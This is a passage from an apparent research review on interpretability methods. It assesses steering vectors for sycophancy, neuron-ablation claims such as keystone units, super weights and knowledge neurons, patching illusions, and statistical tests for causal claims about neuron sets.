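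Comparing 3,000 edges with 100,000 exaggerates the difference, because the steering circuit starts at layer 20 and the other covers the whole network. Still, the steering circuit shows only what later layers do with a push along the persona direction. It leaves out the earlier computation that produces such a push from a prompt, and the later effects of everything else the prompt changes.

Ablating 50 edges, chosen by comparing the two instructions, lowered judged sycophancy from 80.2 to 45.9, while ablating matched random edges lowered it only to 72.0. But the chosen edges reproduced only 8.7% of the difference in the persona coordinate between the two instructions. A small intervention can therefore greatly reduce sycophancy without targeting the components that account for most of that difference.

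In another experiment, on 300 questions, the researchers moved the layer-20 coordinate by twice its natural difference between the two instructions, starting after the first token of the response. This closed only 21.0% of the gap in judged sycophancy between the instructions. Applying a separate direction to the prompt at layer 15 closed 54.5%, and using both closed 74.9%. The two interventions differ in more than timing, so timing alone may not explain the gap between their effects. But the result suggests that the layer-20 direction may account for even less than 30% of the model's own sycophantic responses.

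### Other directions that reduce sycophancy

Kelkar and colleagues found several directions that steer sycophancy well but have little in common with the usual one. If steering identified the mechanism of sycophancy, we might expect only one direction, or a few similar ones, to work well. Kelkar and colleagues compared existing vectors for the roles of Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate, which other researchers had extracted without any sycophancy data, with a vector built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. They tested the vectors on philosophical questions with two answer options, one of which matched the user's stated opinion.

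On average, the role vectors reduced the model's preference for the sycophantic answer 68% as much as the purpose-built vector did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. The role vectors were nearly at right angles to the purpose-built vector, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17.

If the output depends on the sum of two coordinates, increasing either one has the same effect, even though the two directions are at right angles. The role vectors might therefore act through the same later components as the purpose-built vector. They might also change the model's manner more generally, since the Skeptic vector made Qwen write "I must respectfully disagree" even when correcting a plain factual error. In either case, the purpose-built vector's success is little reason to think its direction is the one that represents sycophancy.

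The vectors' names also did not reliably indicate their effects. Steering towards agreeable roles such as Peacekeeper did not reliably increase sycophancy. Steering towards Scientist or Contrarian reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen, steering away from those roles reduced it.

Some of the effect in Qwen may not depend on the vector's direction. Ten random vectors, added at the same strength as the role vectors, lowered the log-odds of the sycophantic answer by 0.76 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.91. If the output responded linearly, random vectors should have no effect on average, since a vector and its opposite are equally likely. The average reduction suggests that disturbing the model has a general effect.

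One possible reason is that a disturbed model chooses more randomly between the two options. Qwen initially gave the sycophantic answer 84% of the time, so more random choices would look like less sycophancy. Gemma started at 59.7%, much closer to chance, and random vectors had little effect on it (−0.15). The role vectors' effects were 2.5–3.8 standard deviations beyond the random-vector average in Gemma, compared with 1.0–1.7 in Qwen, so the evidence that direction matters is much stronger for Gemma.

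*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem in story generation. A random direction lowered the targeted outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at double that. The study's chosen direction still outperformed the random one by 18 to 34 points. But the study used only one random direction as a control, and the spread among Kelkar and colleagues' ten vectors shows how misleading a single draw could be.

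### How reliable is steering?

Steering often works on average but fails on many individual prompts. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) showed this early on with 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. In several sets, steering pushed the model away from the intended answer on almost half of the questions.

Some vectors also worked better when the target answer was labelled "A", and others when it was labelled "B". The labels had been balanced when the vectors were extracted, so balancing alone does not prevent this. A vector's effect may depend partly on such superficial features of the prompt, as well as on the behaviour it is named after.

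Braun and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of questions and found that about a third of the answers moved the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. They also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt. These worked about equally well, but the cosine similarity between pairs ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis that uses 36 sets of questions of the same kind, reports the same pattern. As with the role vectors, several quite different directions can produce similar changes in behaviour.

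Steering was more reliable when the differences in activation between paired answers pointed the same way. Suppose two pairs of answers each give a difference of (2, 0), while another two give (4, 3) and (0, −3). The average is (2, 0) in both cases, but it describes each pair well only in the first. Braun and colleagues suggest that steering is unreliable when no single coherent direction represents the behaviour.

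Braun and colleagues also found that steering worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no such relationship across 50 behaviours, but it measured separation only by the difference between the two groups' averages. Braun and colleagues' measure also accounts for variation within each group. This matters because an average difference of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group separates the groups better than a difference of 10 with a standard deviation of 20. The results may therefore be compatible.

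Multiple-choice tests also say little about whether steered text is any good. AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, has a language model rate each response from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the intended concept, follows the instruction, and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. A method therefore can't score well by forcing in the concept and ruining the rest of the response. In the benchmark's original tests, simple baselines steered better than features from sparse autoencoders, and asking for the concept in the prompt was much more effective than either.

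Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this was partly unfair to sparse autoencoders, because the features had poor labels. When they chose and labelled features using tagged posts from online forums, steering worked almost as well as a light form of fine-tuning, though still worse than prompting. So if a feature doesn't steer the model towards what its label describes, that might mean only that the label is wrong.

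Two more recent benchmarks are useful for deciding whether to deploy a steering method. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) keeps the settings fixed and tests whether the model retains its abilities and whether steering still works under stress. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises AxBench's concepts as often very narrow and organises its own from broad to specific.

### What does an optimised set of units prove?

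Some researchers search for a small set of units that is enough to produce a behaviour. Ernst and colleagues searched among individual coordinates of attention-head outputs. Their 12 main tasks were simple, such as translating a word into French or naming a country's capital. A prompt like "Q: loved A:" doesn't show that the word should be translated, unless worked examples come first, and the study used ten.

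The search first measures how much each unit's activation differs, on average, between prompts with and without examples. It multiplies this difference by an estimate of how strongly the unit affects the correct answer, and selects the units with the largest products. It then adjusts which units to change and by how much in up to 50 steps, and restarts several times from different points.

Changing 64 units raised average accuracy on prompts without examples from 1–28% to 86–98%, depending on the model and the type of task. For many tasks, 4–32 units were enough. An established method that adds a vector to the whole residual stream reached 33–63% in the two models where it could be tested, even with the best layer chosen for each task.

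The units worked when tested on new words, so the search had not just memorised answers. The result shows that a few units can select the task, which the rest of the network then carries out. The model could already translate "loved", so the search did not have to find a way to do it.

It is much less clear that worked examples normally act through the same units. Llama 3.2 3B has 86,016 such units, which gives more than 10²⁰⁰ possible sets of 64, and the search can also adjust the strength of every unit, so many different sets may work. The final sets differed considerably from those favoured by the initial estimates, which were also fairly effective. The small sets that Oskin found sufficient for a prediction also varied with the starting point.

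A more direct test would reverse the experiment by keeping the ten examples in the prompt and setting the selected units to the values they have without examples. If accuracy stayed high, the effect of the examples would not depend on those units.

Ernst and colleagues also applied their method to AxBench, where it needed more units to match the best recent steering methods. When they used 256 units per concept in the larger Gemma model, 81 units appeared in more than 80% of the successful sets, although the concepts ranged from grammar to informal speech. These shared units probably help express many concepts. A researcher who studied only one concept could easily mistake them for part of a mechanism specific to that concept.

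The strength of an intervention matters too. In *WASD*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched for small sets of "neurons" that keep a model's next token the same when the prompt changes. These units come from a replacement model trained to be easier to interpret, so they are not ordinary neurons either. On a set of sentences with positive or negative sentiment, an average of 1.5 units kept the output the same for about 92% of altered prompts.

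But this required fixing each unit at 6.5 times the highest activation recorded for it on the original and altered prompts. The choice of units did matter. Fixing the three to ten units with the largest estimated contributions, at multiples tuned for each set size, preserved the output in only 31–46% of cases. Yu and colleagues warn that too high a multiple can make a single unit seem more important than it is. If a unit is sufficient only far above its recorded range, the result shows that the unit can force the model's output, but it doesn't show what the unit does when the model classifies a sentence.

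### Switching on a dormant pathway

Using only values from real runs does not entirely solve the problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching along a direction can create a pathway that the model does not otherwise use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x), output = 2 × unit 2 + unit 3

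Unit 1 varies with the input, but nothing reads it. Unit 2 is dormant, which means that it could affect the output but is always zero. Unit 3 does all the work. The table shows what happens when we run the network on an input of 1 and patch in values from a run with an input of 5:

| What we patch | Hidden units after patching | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
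| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the direction is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ along it because unit 1 changes from 1 to 5. Patching spreads that change over both units, adding 2 to each, and the change in unit 2 raises the output to 5. This works as well as patching unit 3, even though neither unit 1 nor unit 2 helps produce the original output. Steering can get the same output of 5 by adding 2 to the dormant unit 2 alone.

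Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using the two-name task from the studies of backup heads. Patching a whole feed-forward block increased the model's preference for the correct name by 8% instead of reducing it. But when they patched only one direction within that block, a direction they had trained to have a large effect, the preference fell by 46.7%.

Removing the part of the direction that could not affect the block's output left a reduction of only 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream did much better in the same test, with the reduction falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

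This effect can arise in many ways in feed-forward blocks. Each block in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden activations are disconnected from the output. A trained direction can combine any of these with a dormant dimension.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later weights ignore, so even a genuine representation can have a disconnected part. In the small network, for example, raising unit 3 by 2 and lowering unit 2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so unit 3 is partly disconnected. They calculate that removing that part leaves only 20% of unit 3's effect, so the test would wrongly reject unit 3 even though it produces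 all of the output.

This calculation depends on the fact that Wu and colleagues do not rescale the direction to length 1 after removing part of it. If we rescale it, patching gives an output of 5 both for unit 3 and for the mix of units 1 and 2. The test then can't distinguish them, because the network has only one output and so only one direction that is fully connected to it. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden units would make the mixed direction look like the genuine one. The example shows how the effect can arise, but it doesn't establish how to detect it in a real model.

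Wu and colleagues also note that the 46.7% reduction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they see as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already answered this objection. They argue that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. This is a reasonable defence of the measure, but it does not show that the direction is part of the normal mechanism.

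A result is suspicious when patching one part of a component has a larger effect than patching the whole component. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that, to a first approximation, this happens exactly when the rest of the component moves the output in the opposite direction. Suppose a prompt changes the activation by (1, 0) and the output is the sum of both coordinates. Patching the whole change raises the output by 1. Patching only along the direction halfway in angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises it by 1.21, because that direction also changes the second coordinate, which the prompt does not affect.

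A search that rewards larger effects tends to select such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by changing only the training objective, from producing the largest possible effect to matching the effect of patching the whole activation. This removed most of the excess.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu obtained the sycophancy direction by averaging, not by training it to have a large effect. Swapping the activation's coordinate along this direction had a smaller effect than swapping the whole activation (29.7% against 80.8%), and the rest of the activation pushed the output the same way. So a dormant pathway probably doesn't inflate the estimate that this direction carries about 30% of the instruction's effect.

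## When do a few neurons really matter, and what became of earlier claims?

A few units can be essential to a language model. One 8-billion-parameter model cannot answer any benchmark questions after 90 units are removed, and in some models removing a single weight ruins the output. But these units support almost everything the model does, so they do not control any one behaviour specifically. Researchers have also found units with narrower roles, but these explain only part of hallucination. Later scrutiny by other researchers weakened the best-known earlier claim, that individual neurons store facts.

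### Units that break the whole model

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for what they call keystone neurons. They use "neuron" for any row or column of a weight matrix, including the matrices inside attention heads, so I will call these "units". They gave each model four prompts, one each on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and non-English arithmetic. For each prompt, they listed the most active units in every matrix, and kept only those that appeared on all four lists. They then removed more and more of the top-ranked units until the model broke.

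In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this took 90 of 1,245,184 units. The table shows the result and several controls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts existing text. At a perplexity of 12, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

| Units removed | General knowledge | Mathematics | Coding | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.6% | 53.2% | 11.8 |
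| 90 keystone units | 0% | 0% | 0% | 522 |
| 90 random units | 70.6% | 48.6% | 54.5% | 11.8 |
| 90 random units from one type of matrix (lowest of six results) | 70.2% | 45.0% | 52.6% | not given |
| 90 units with large weights | 67.6% | 29.5% | 44.3% | 13.6 |
| 14,272 random units | 49.7% | 13.0% | 29.9% | 19.0 |
| 144,064 random units | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7,910 |

About 1,600 times as many randomly chosen units had to be removed before every score fell to zero. Setting the keystone units to their average activation instead of zero also reduced every score to zero, so the collapse is not just an artefact of setting activations to zero.

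The selection is also stable. When Ji and colleagues repeated it with five different groups of prompts, the overlap between the selected sets, measured by the average Jaccard index, was between 0.74 and 0.97, depending on the model. The index was 0.47 for H-Neurons selected from resampled trivia questions.

The controls are better than those in most of the studies discussed so far, but none is matched for how much the removal disturbs the model. Ji and colleagues chose keystone units for their high activity, so removing them probably changes the model's activations much more than removing 90 random units does. Large weights also explain more of the effect in some models than in others. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing units with large weights cut the mathematics score from 74.8% to 10.8%.

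The general-knowledge questions have four options, so a model that guessed would score about 25%, and one that scores zero must be failing to give answers in a form the scoring program accepts. In Qwen3-8B, removing the keystone units reduced every score to zero but raised perplexity only from 15.7 to 19.5. The model could still predict existing text fairly well, so the paper's description, "complete capability collapse", seems too strong for Qwen3-8B.

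### One weight can be enough

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024; not the *WASD* group) reports an earlier and even more extreme result. In Llama-7B, the researchers set to zero a single number, which they call a "super weight", in W_down, the matrix through which neurons write to the residual stream. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights lowered accuracy by less than one point.

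Yu and colleagues also worked out part of the mechanism. In an early layer, a neuron's unusually large activation is multiplied by an unusually large weight, and the product dominates one coordinate of the residual stream. That huge value persists through the later layers. When they deleted the weight but restored the huge value, they recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. Much of the weight's importance must therefore come from its other effects.

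Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment in ten models. Yu and colleagues had published the positions of the super weights for five of these models, and removing those weights raised perplexity at least several hundredfold. In the other five, removing the two largest weights in W_down had no measurable effect. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the phenomenon "does not universally apply to all LLMs".

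I don't think the second set of results supports this conclusion. Yu and colleagues had found super weights by looking for spikes in activations, and pointed out that a super weight need not be the largest weight. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, did find a fragile set in one of the five models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and in the instruction-tuned versions of two others. They ranked units by how much adding noise to the input changed their activations, then removed them in order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Across 21 models with up to 72 billion parameters, this took removing between 3 and 45 units. They use "neuron" very broadly, counting over 1.1 billion in the largest model.

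In their most useful experiment, Qin and colleagues removed every combination of the four critical units in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Removing any one raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and removing any three raised it to at most 24.9, but removing all four raised it to about 1.6 million. Testing the units one at a time would have missed their combined effect, as with the interchangeable components in the discussion of self-repair.

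### Why a vital unit does not control a behaviour

Removing the keystone units reduced all four benchmark scores by 100%. The specificity formula given earlier divides the effect on a target behaviour by the sum of the effects on the target and control behaviours, so the specificity for each benchmark is 1/4, the lowest value possible when the target score falls to zero. If someone measured only factual accuracy, these units would look like excellent "fact neurons", and they would look equally good as mathematics or coding neurons if only those abilities were tested.

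Yu and colleagues report that super weights suppress stopwords (very common words and punctuation marks), a description that may be accurate but misleading. Removing Llama-7B's super weight roughly doubled the probability of "the" and raised that of the comma about tenfold. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. This may be a symptom of wider damage, because a model that can no longer use its input would probably fall back on common words.

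Scaling helps to separate the two kinds of unit. When Ji and colleagues scaled keystone units in two Qwen2.5 models, benchmark scores fell steeply whether they scaled the units up or down. Scaling a unit that controls a behaviour should increase the behaviour in one direction and reduce it in the other, and scaling H-Neurons had roughly this effect on compliance. H-Neurons therefore look more like controls than keystone units do, though their effect is far smaller.

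It also helps to measure general ability alongside the target behaviour. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) did this with models that describe images. Removing 70 of the 9,216 neurons in the component that passes image information to the language model cut a standard score for how well descriptions matched a picture of a dog by 30%. Perplexity also rose noticeably, from 1.75 to 4.40, but removing critical neurons from the language model itself destroyed both the descriptions and general language ability.

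Other weights may be able to do the job of even a vital one. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, reports that after a super weight was deleted from OLMo-1B, training a small patch to one row of a matrix recovered about 93% of the lost performance. The patch learned a different solution spread over many weights rather than recreating the missing one.

Important weights are not necessarily good ones to train. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest weights in OLMo-1B, from 100 to 8,192 of them, accuracy on a four-option science test fell from 60.7% to about 25%, the level of chance. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights from the same type of matrix raised accuracy to 64.2%, although they ran this control only once. But Ji and colleagues found that training only keystone units improved mathematics and safety classification more than training the whole model did. However, they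 did not train a random set of the same size, so we can't tell whether the choice of units was responsible.

### Neurons that adjust confidence

The clearest case of a few neurons with a specific role is a group that regulates the model's confidence in its next token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied these "entropy neurons" in the last feed-forward block. They have large output weights but hardly favour any token over another, so they look useless if one measures only their direct effect on the logits.

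Entropy neurons act through LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. They lengthen the stream in directions that barely affect any logit, so the divisor grows and all the logits shrink. Suppose two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, which gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%. If the divisor doubles, the logits become 2 and 1 and the probabilities become 73% and 27%, so the model's confidence falls but the first token remains the more likely.

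GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and entropy neurons write almost entirely to about a dozen directions that have almost no effect on the logits. Stolfo and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism by setting each neuron to its average activation, first letting the LayerNorm divisor change and then holding it fixed. For 100 random neurons, the effect on prediction error was about the same either way. For six entropy neurons, holding the divisor fixed removed much of the effect, and in some cases almost all of it.

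This is strong evidence, because the neurons' effect can be predicted from their weights and the intervention blocks that specific route. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several model families, including Llama 2 7B. They also described "token frequency neurons", which move the model's predictions towards or away from each token's overall frequency. Neurons that lower confidence made predictions worse when the model was right and better when it was wrong, so they hedge against confident mistakes.

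Entropy neurons probably explain little of hallucination. They rarely change which token is most likely, so a model that always outputs its most likely token would usually give the same false answer without them. They could matter more when the model samples its answers at random, because a less confident model's answers vary more. They have no obvious role in whether the model gives a name or says "I don't know".

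Entropy neurons also don't seem to explain how training an assistant changes its confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) selected ten entropy neurons in each model and found that base models and their post-trained versions had mostly the same ones, with very similar weights. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes entropy neurons, which help calibrate the final probabilities, from the process of working out how confident to be while generating an answer.

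### Declining to answer by default

Research on whether a model recognises a name bears more directly on hallucination. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar people, films and other entities. Steering a chat model with the "unknown" features could make it decline questions about entities it knew, while the "known" features could make it invent details about unfamiliar entities instead of declining to answer.

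*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A "can't answer" signal is active by default when a user asks a question, and features that respond to familiar names switch it off. When the researchers activated those features on a question about an invented person, the model made up an answer. When they suppressed the features on a question about Michael Jordan, the model tended to decline to answer.

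This account predicts that if a name is familiar enough to switch off the default but the model doesn't know the particular fact, the model will answer anyway and hallucinate. In the invented quiz model at the start of this report, the word "celebrated" had much the same effect as a familiar name.

The account covers an important kind of hallucination, in which the model should have said "I don't know". It explains much less about why a model miscounts the letters in a word or adds a false detail while summarising a document. Even for questions about people, steering shows that a familiarity signal can cause a false answer, but not what share of ordinary false answers it causes. To estimate that share, researchers would need to take questions the model gets wrong without intervention, restore the "can't answer" signal, and count how many false answers become refusals. They would also need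 to check how many correct answers are lost.

These features may also help explain H-Neurons. If H-Neurons mainly signal uncertainty, they should be more active when the "unknown" features are active, and steering with the "known" features should make them less active. Testing this would require finding the features and the H-Neurons in the same model.

### Do neurons store facts?

The idea that small sets of neurons control what a model asserts is older than H-Neurons. Dai and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* that particular neurons store particular facts, such as the capital of a country. They studied BERT, an earlier language model that fills in missing words.

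To find these neurons, they used a technique called integrated gradients. It estimates how much a neuron adds to the probability of the correct answer as its activation rises from zero to its normal value:

score = (z / m) × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_m)

Here z is the neuron's normal activation, m is the number of steps, and s_k is the slope at step k, or how fast the probability rises with the activation there. Suppose z is 4, there are four steps, and the slopes are 0, 0.02, 0.08 and 0.10. The score is then (4/4) × (0 + 0.02 + 0.08 + 0.10) = 0.20, so the neuron adds about 20 percentage points to the probability. Using only the last slope would double the estimate to 4 × 0.10, or 40 points.

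Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly across different wordings of the same fact. Suppressing them made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. According to Ji and colleagues' summary, changing only these neurons could flip the targeted answers.

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu and colleagues (2024) objected to calling what such neurons store "knowledge", though they did not dispute that editing the neurons can change a model's output. They found that the same methods could locate and edit grammatical patterns, such as whether "this" or "these" goes with a noun. Edits to facts also often failed to carry over to related statements, even though they should have if the model's knowledge had changed. They concluded that the neurons hold complex patterns of tokens, and that explaining how a model recalls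 facts also requires looking at attention.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, examined a method that, like Dai and colleagues' method, scores neurons only by the probability of the correct answer. On 300 multiple-choice questions, amplifying the selected neurons raised the probability of the correct option by 139% on average, but also raised that of the wrong options by 106%. Suppressing the neurons lowered the probability of all four options on 272 of the questions. The scoring method may therefore have selected many neurons that help the model produce any answer letter, whether or not it is correct.

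### Finding a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested whether the best place to change a fact in a model is the place where it seems to be stored. To find that place, the study used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Researchers add noise to the tokens that name the subject, so that the model no longer gives the right answer, and then restore the original activations one layer at a time. Tracing "locates" the fact in the layers where this brings back the right answer.

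Hase and colleagues then edited the weights at different layers to make the model give a new answer. The tracing results for a fact were almost no help in predicting which layer would be best to edit. The choice of layer alone predicted an edit's success much better.

An edit can change a model's answer at a different layer from the one where the original fact enters. Suppose a fact enters the residual stream at layer 6 and adds 3 to the logit of "Paris". An edit at layer 15 that adds 5 to the logit of "Rome" when the prompt mentions France will change the answer, even though the original fact is untouched. Tracing identifies activations that are enough to restore the old answer, which doesn't necessarily show which weights can be edited to produce a new one. Similarly, being able to steer sycophancy doesn't necessarily show what normally produces it.

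The result means that a successful edit is poor evidence that a researcher has found where the model stores a fact. It doesn't show that causal tracing is wrong about where the information is.

### Good neurons and bad neurons

Li and colleagues studied whole tasks instead of single facts. They looked for "good" neurons, which raise the probability of the correct option relative to the wrong ones, and "bad" neurons, which lower it. The tasks were identifying types of names, dividing sentences into phrases, judging sentiment, and commonsense reasoning. To reduce the effect of lucky guesses, they asked each question three times, with the options in a different order each time.

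Silencing good neurons and doubling the activations of bad ones, 100 neurons in total, reduced Llama 2 7B's accuracy by an average of 51.4% in relative terms (a fall from 60% to 30% would be 50%). Changing 100 random neurons had almost no effect. A version of Dai and colleagues' method adapted to whole tasks reduced accuracy by 12.8%, but this is not a fair test of their original claim, which was about individual facts.

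The comparison also favours Li and colleagues' method. They tried mixtures ranging from all good neurons to all bad ones and reported the mixture that worked best. Because the range included using only one kind, the best mixture could hardly do worse than either kind alone. They describe its advantage as support for their theory that the two kinds work in opposition, but part of that advantage would have appeared even if the theory were false.

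Many of the effects were also not specific to one task. Li and colleagues collected 100 neurons that appeared in the sets for more than one task. In Llama 2 7B, changing these neurons reduced accuracy across the four tasks by an average of 38.5%. In Baichuan 2-7B, the average reduction was 53.0%, compared with 54.2% for the sets chosen separately for each task. A researcher who studied only sentiment in that model could easily have mistaken general question-answering neurons for sentiment neurons.

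After removing the shared neurons, Li and colleagues tested what happened to one task when they tried to improve another in Llama 2 7B:

| Neurons adjusted to improve | Change in sentiment accuracy | Change in commonsense accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | +10.7% | −11.8% |
| Commonsense reasoning | −18.3% | +10.7% |

They conclude that the same neurons can help one task and harm another. The experiment shows this for groups of 1,200 and 500 neurons, but it did not test neurons individually, so some neurons in a group might help sentiment while others harm commonsense reasoning. Either way, silencing a set of neurons to reduce hallucination can improve that behaviour while causing a loss of similar size elsewhere.

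### Why some claims lasted

Later work challenged the names researchers gave these neurons more than the finding that changing them has an effect. Knowledge neurons do influence answers, but the word "knowledge" implies that this influence extends to related statements and doesn't come from a more general pattern. The claim that a weight is vital to the model is much weaker, and a large rise in perplexity without that weight is enough to support it.

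The same problem affects other broad labels. In *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) found groups of neurons whose activity consistently matched each of six emotions. Removing these groups made the model much worse at predicting some of the emotions, but its accuracy on others stayed about the same or improved. A group's activity therefore didn't reliably show whether removing it would reduce accuracy.

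The claim about super weights also lasted because it was easy to check. Yu and colleagues published the exact position of each one, so Subramanian and colleagues could delete the same weights and compare the results. Replication is harder when a selection procedure returns different neurons on each run, because a failure may mean either that the claim is false or that the procedure chose the wrong neurons.

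Stolfo and colleagues could also predict which route the effect of entropy neurons should take and what should happen if they blocked it. There is no comparable prediction yet for the claim that H-Neurons drive over-compliance, since several mechanisms could produce the changes in behaviour that Gao and colleagues predicted. Researchers could make a more demanding prediction by specifying which later components respond to H-Neurons. Blocking those components should then stop H-Neuron amplification from making the model more compliant.

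## What evidence should such a claim have to meet?

The evidence needed depends on the claim. A probe that is accurate on new questions is enough to show that some neurons predict hallucination. Showing that those neurons produce hallucination on ordinary prompts also requires evidence that the prompts lead to hallucination by changing the neurons' activity. The table gives a test for each of the eight claims that "cause" may stand for.

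| The set of neurons... | Test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| predicts the behaviour | Train a probe on the set and apply it to new examples | The probe beats chance and simple cues such as answer length |
| can change the behaviour | Scale, ablate or steer the set | The behaviour changes more than it does with matched random sets |
| is necessary | Remove the set | Most of the behaviour disappears |
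| is sufficient | Keep only the set working normally | Most of the behaviour remains |
| mediates a prompt's effect | Swap the set's activations between paired prompts | The swap removes a substantial share of the effect |
| is specific | Measure other abilities during the intervention | They barely change |
| is the only such set | Look for other sets, including neurons that correlate with the selected ones | No other set works as well |
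| matters in general | Repeat the tests on new tasks, phrasings and models | The results hold |

### The formulas, with an example

The tests for necessity, sufficiency and mediation can share a yardstick, which is how much the prompt changes the behaviour when nobody intervenes. Let m₊ be the score for the behaviour on prompts that bring it about, and m₋ the score on matching prompts that do not. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu use formulas of this kind:

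recovery = (m_only − m₋) / (m₊ − m₋)

loss = (m₊ − m_removed) / (m₊ − m₋)

share removed = (m₊ − m_swapped) / (m₊ − m₋)

For m_only, the set of neurons keeps its activations from the first prompt, and the rest of the model takes its activations from the second. For m_removed, each neuron in the set takes a fixed value such as zero. For m_swapped, the set takes its activations from the second prompt while the rest of the model runs on the first.

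Suppose a study claims that 40 neurons make a model endorse a user's wrong answer. The researchers ask each question twice, once with the user's opinion and once without, and get these results:

| Condition | Replies endorsing the wrong answer | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| User states a wrong answer | 70% | |
| User states no opinion | 20% | |
| Only the set keeps its values from the opinion prompt | 30% | recovery = (30 − 20) / 50 = 0.2 |
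| Set at zero | 40% | loss = (70 − 40) / 50 = 0.6 |
| Set's values swapped | 60% | share removed = (70 − 60) / 50 = 0.2 |

The swap shows that only a fifth of the opinion's effect passes through the neurons, although the loss alone would suggest that they account for most of the sycophancy. The two results can differ this much if the model relies on the neurons but the opinion barely changes their activity. The size of the loss also depends on the denominator. The necessity formula that Barez and colleagues give divides by the intact score instead of the prompt's effect, and would put the same ablation at 1 − 40/70 = 0.43.

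Recovery and share removed can also differ. If either of two sets is enough to carry the opinion, each has a recovery of 1 and a share removed of 0. These values are reversed if the model needs both sets. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu found something close to this second pattern for instructed sycophancy. Giving 9,776 connections their values from the non-sycophantic run removed 101.1% of the instruction's effect, but those connections alone recovered only 16.9%.

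Zeroing the 40 neurons lowered the endorsement rate by 30 points. To find out whether any 40 similar neurons would do the same, the researchers repeat the ablation on N random sets, matched for layer and size of contribution, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random sets with an effect at least as large) / (N + 1)

If 3 of 99 random sets lower the rate by 30 points or more, p is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.04. The added 1s count the selected set itself, so with N random sets p cannot fall below 1/(N + 1), and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random sets. Nguyen's replication of the over-compliance effect used eight random sets on one test and three on the other, so p could not have been lower than 0.11 on the first or 0.25 on the second, however large the effect.

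Comparing the chosen neurons with random sets is unfair if the researchers searched for neurons with a large effect and then measured that effect on the same questions, because they didn't choose the random sets for their effect. They can avoid this by measuring the effect on new questions, or by repeating the whole search many times with shuffled labels and comparing the real result with the results from the shuffled labels.

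### Ruling out chance

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems. It recommends repeating an interpretability analysis on copies of the model with random weights and applying the p-value formula above to the results.

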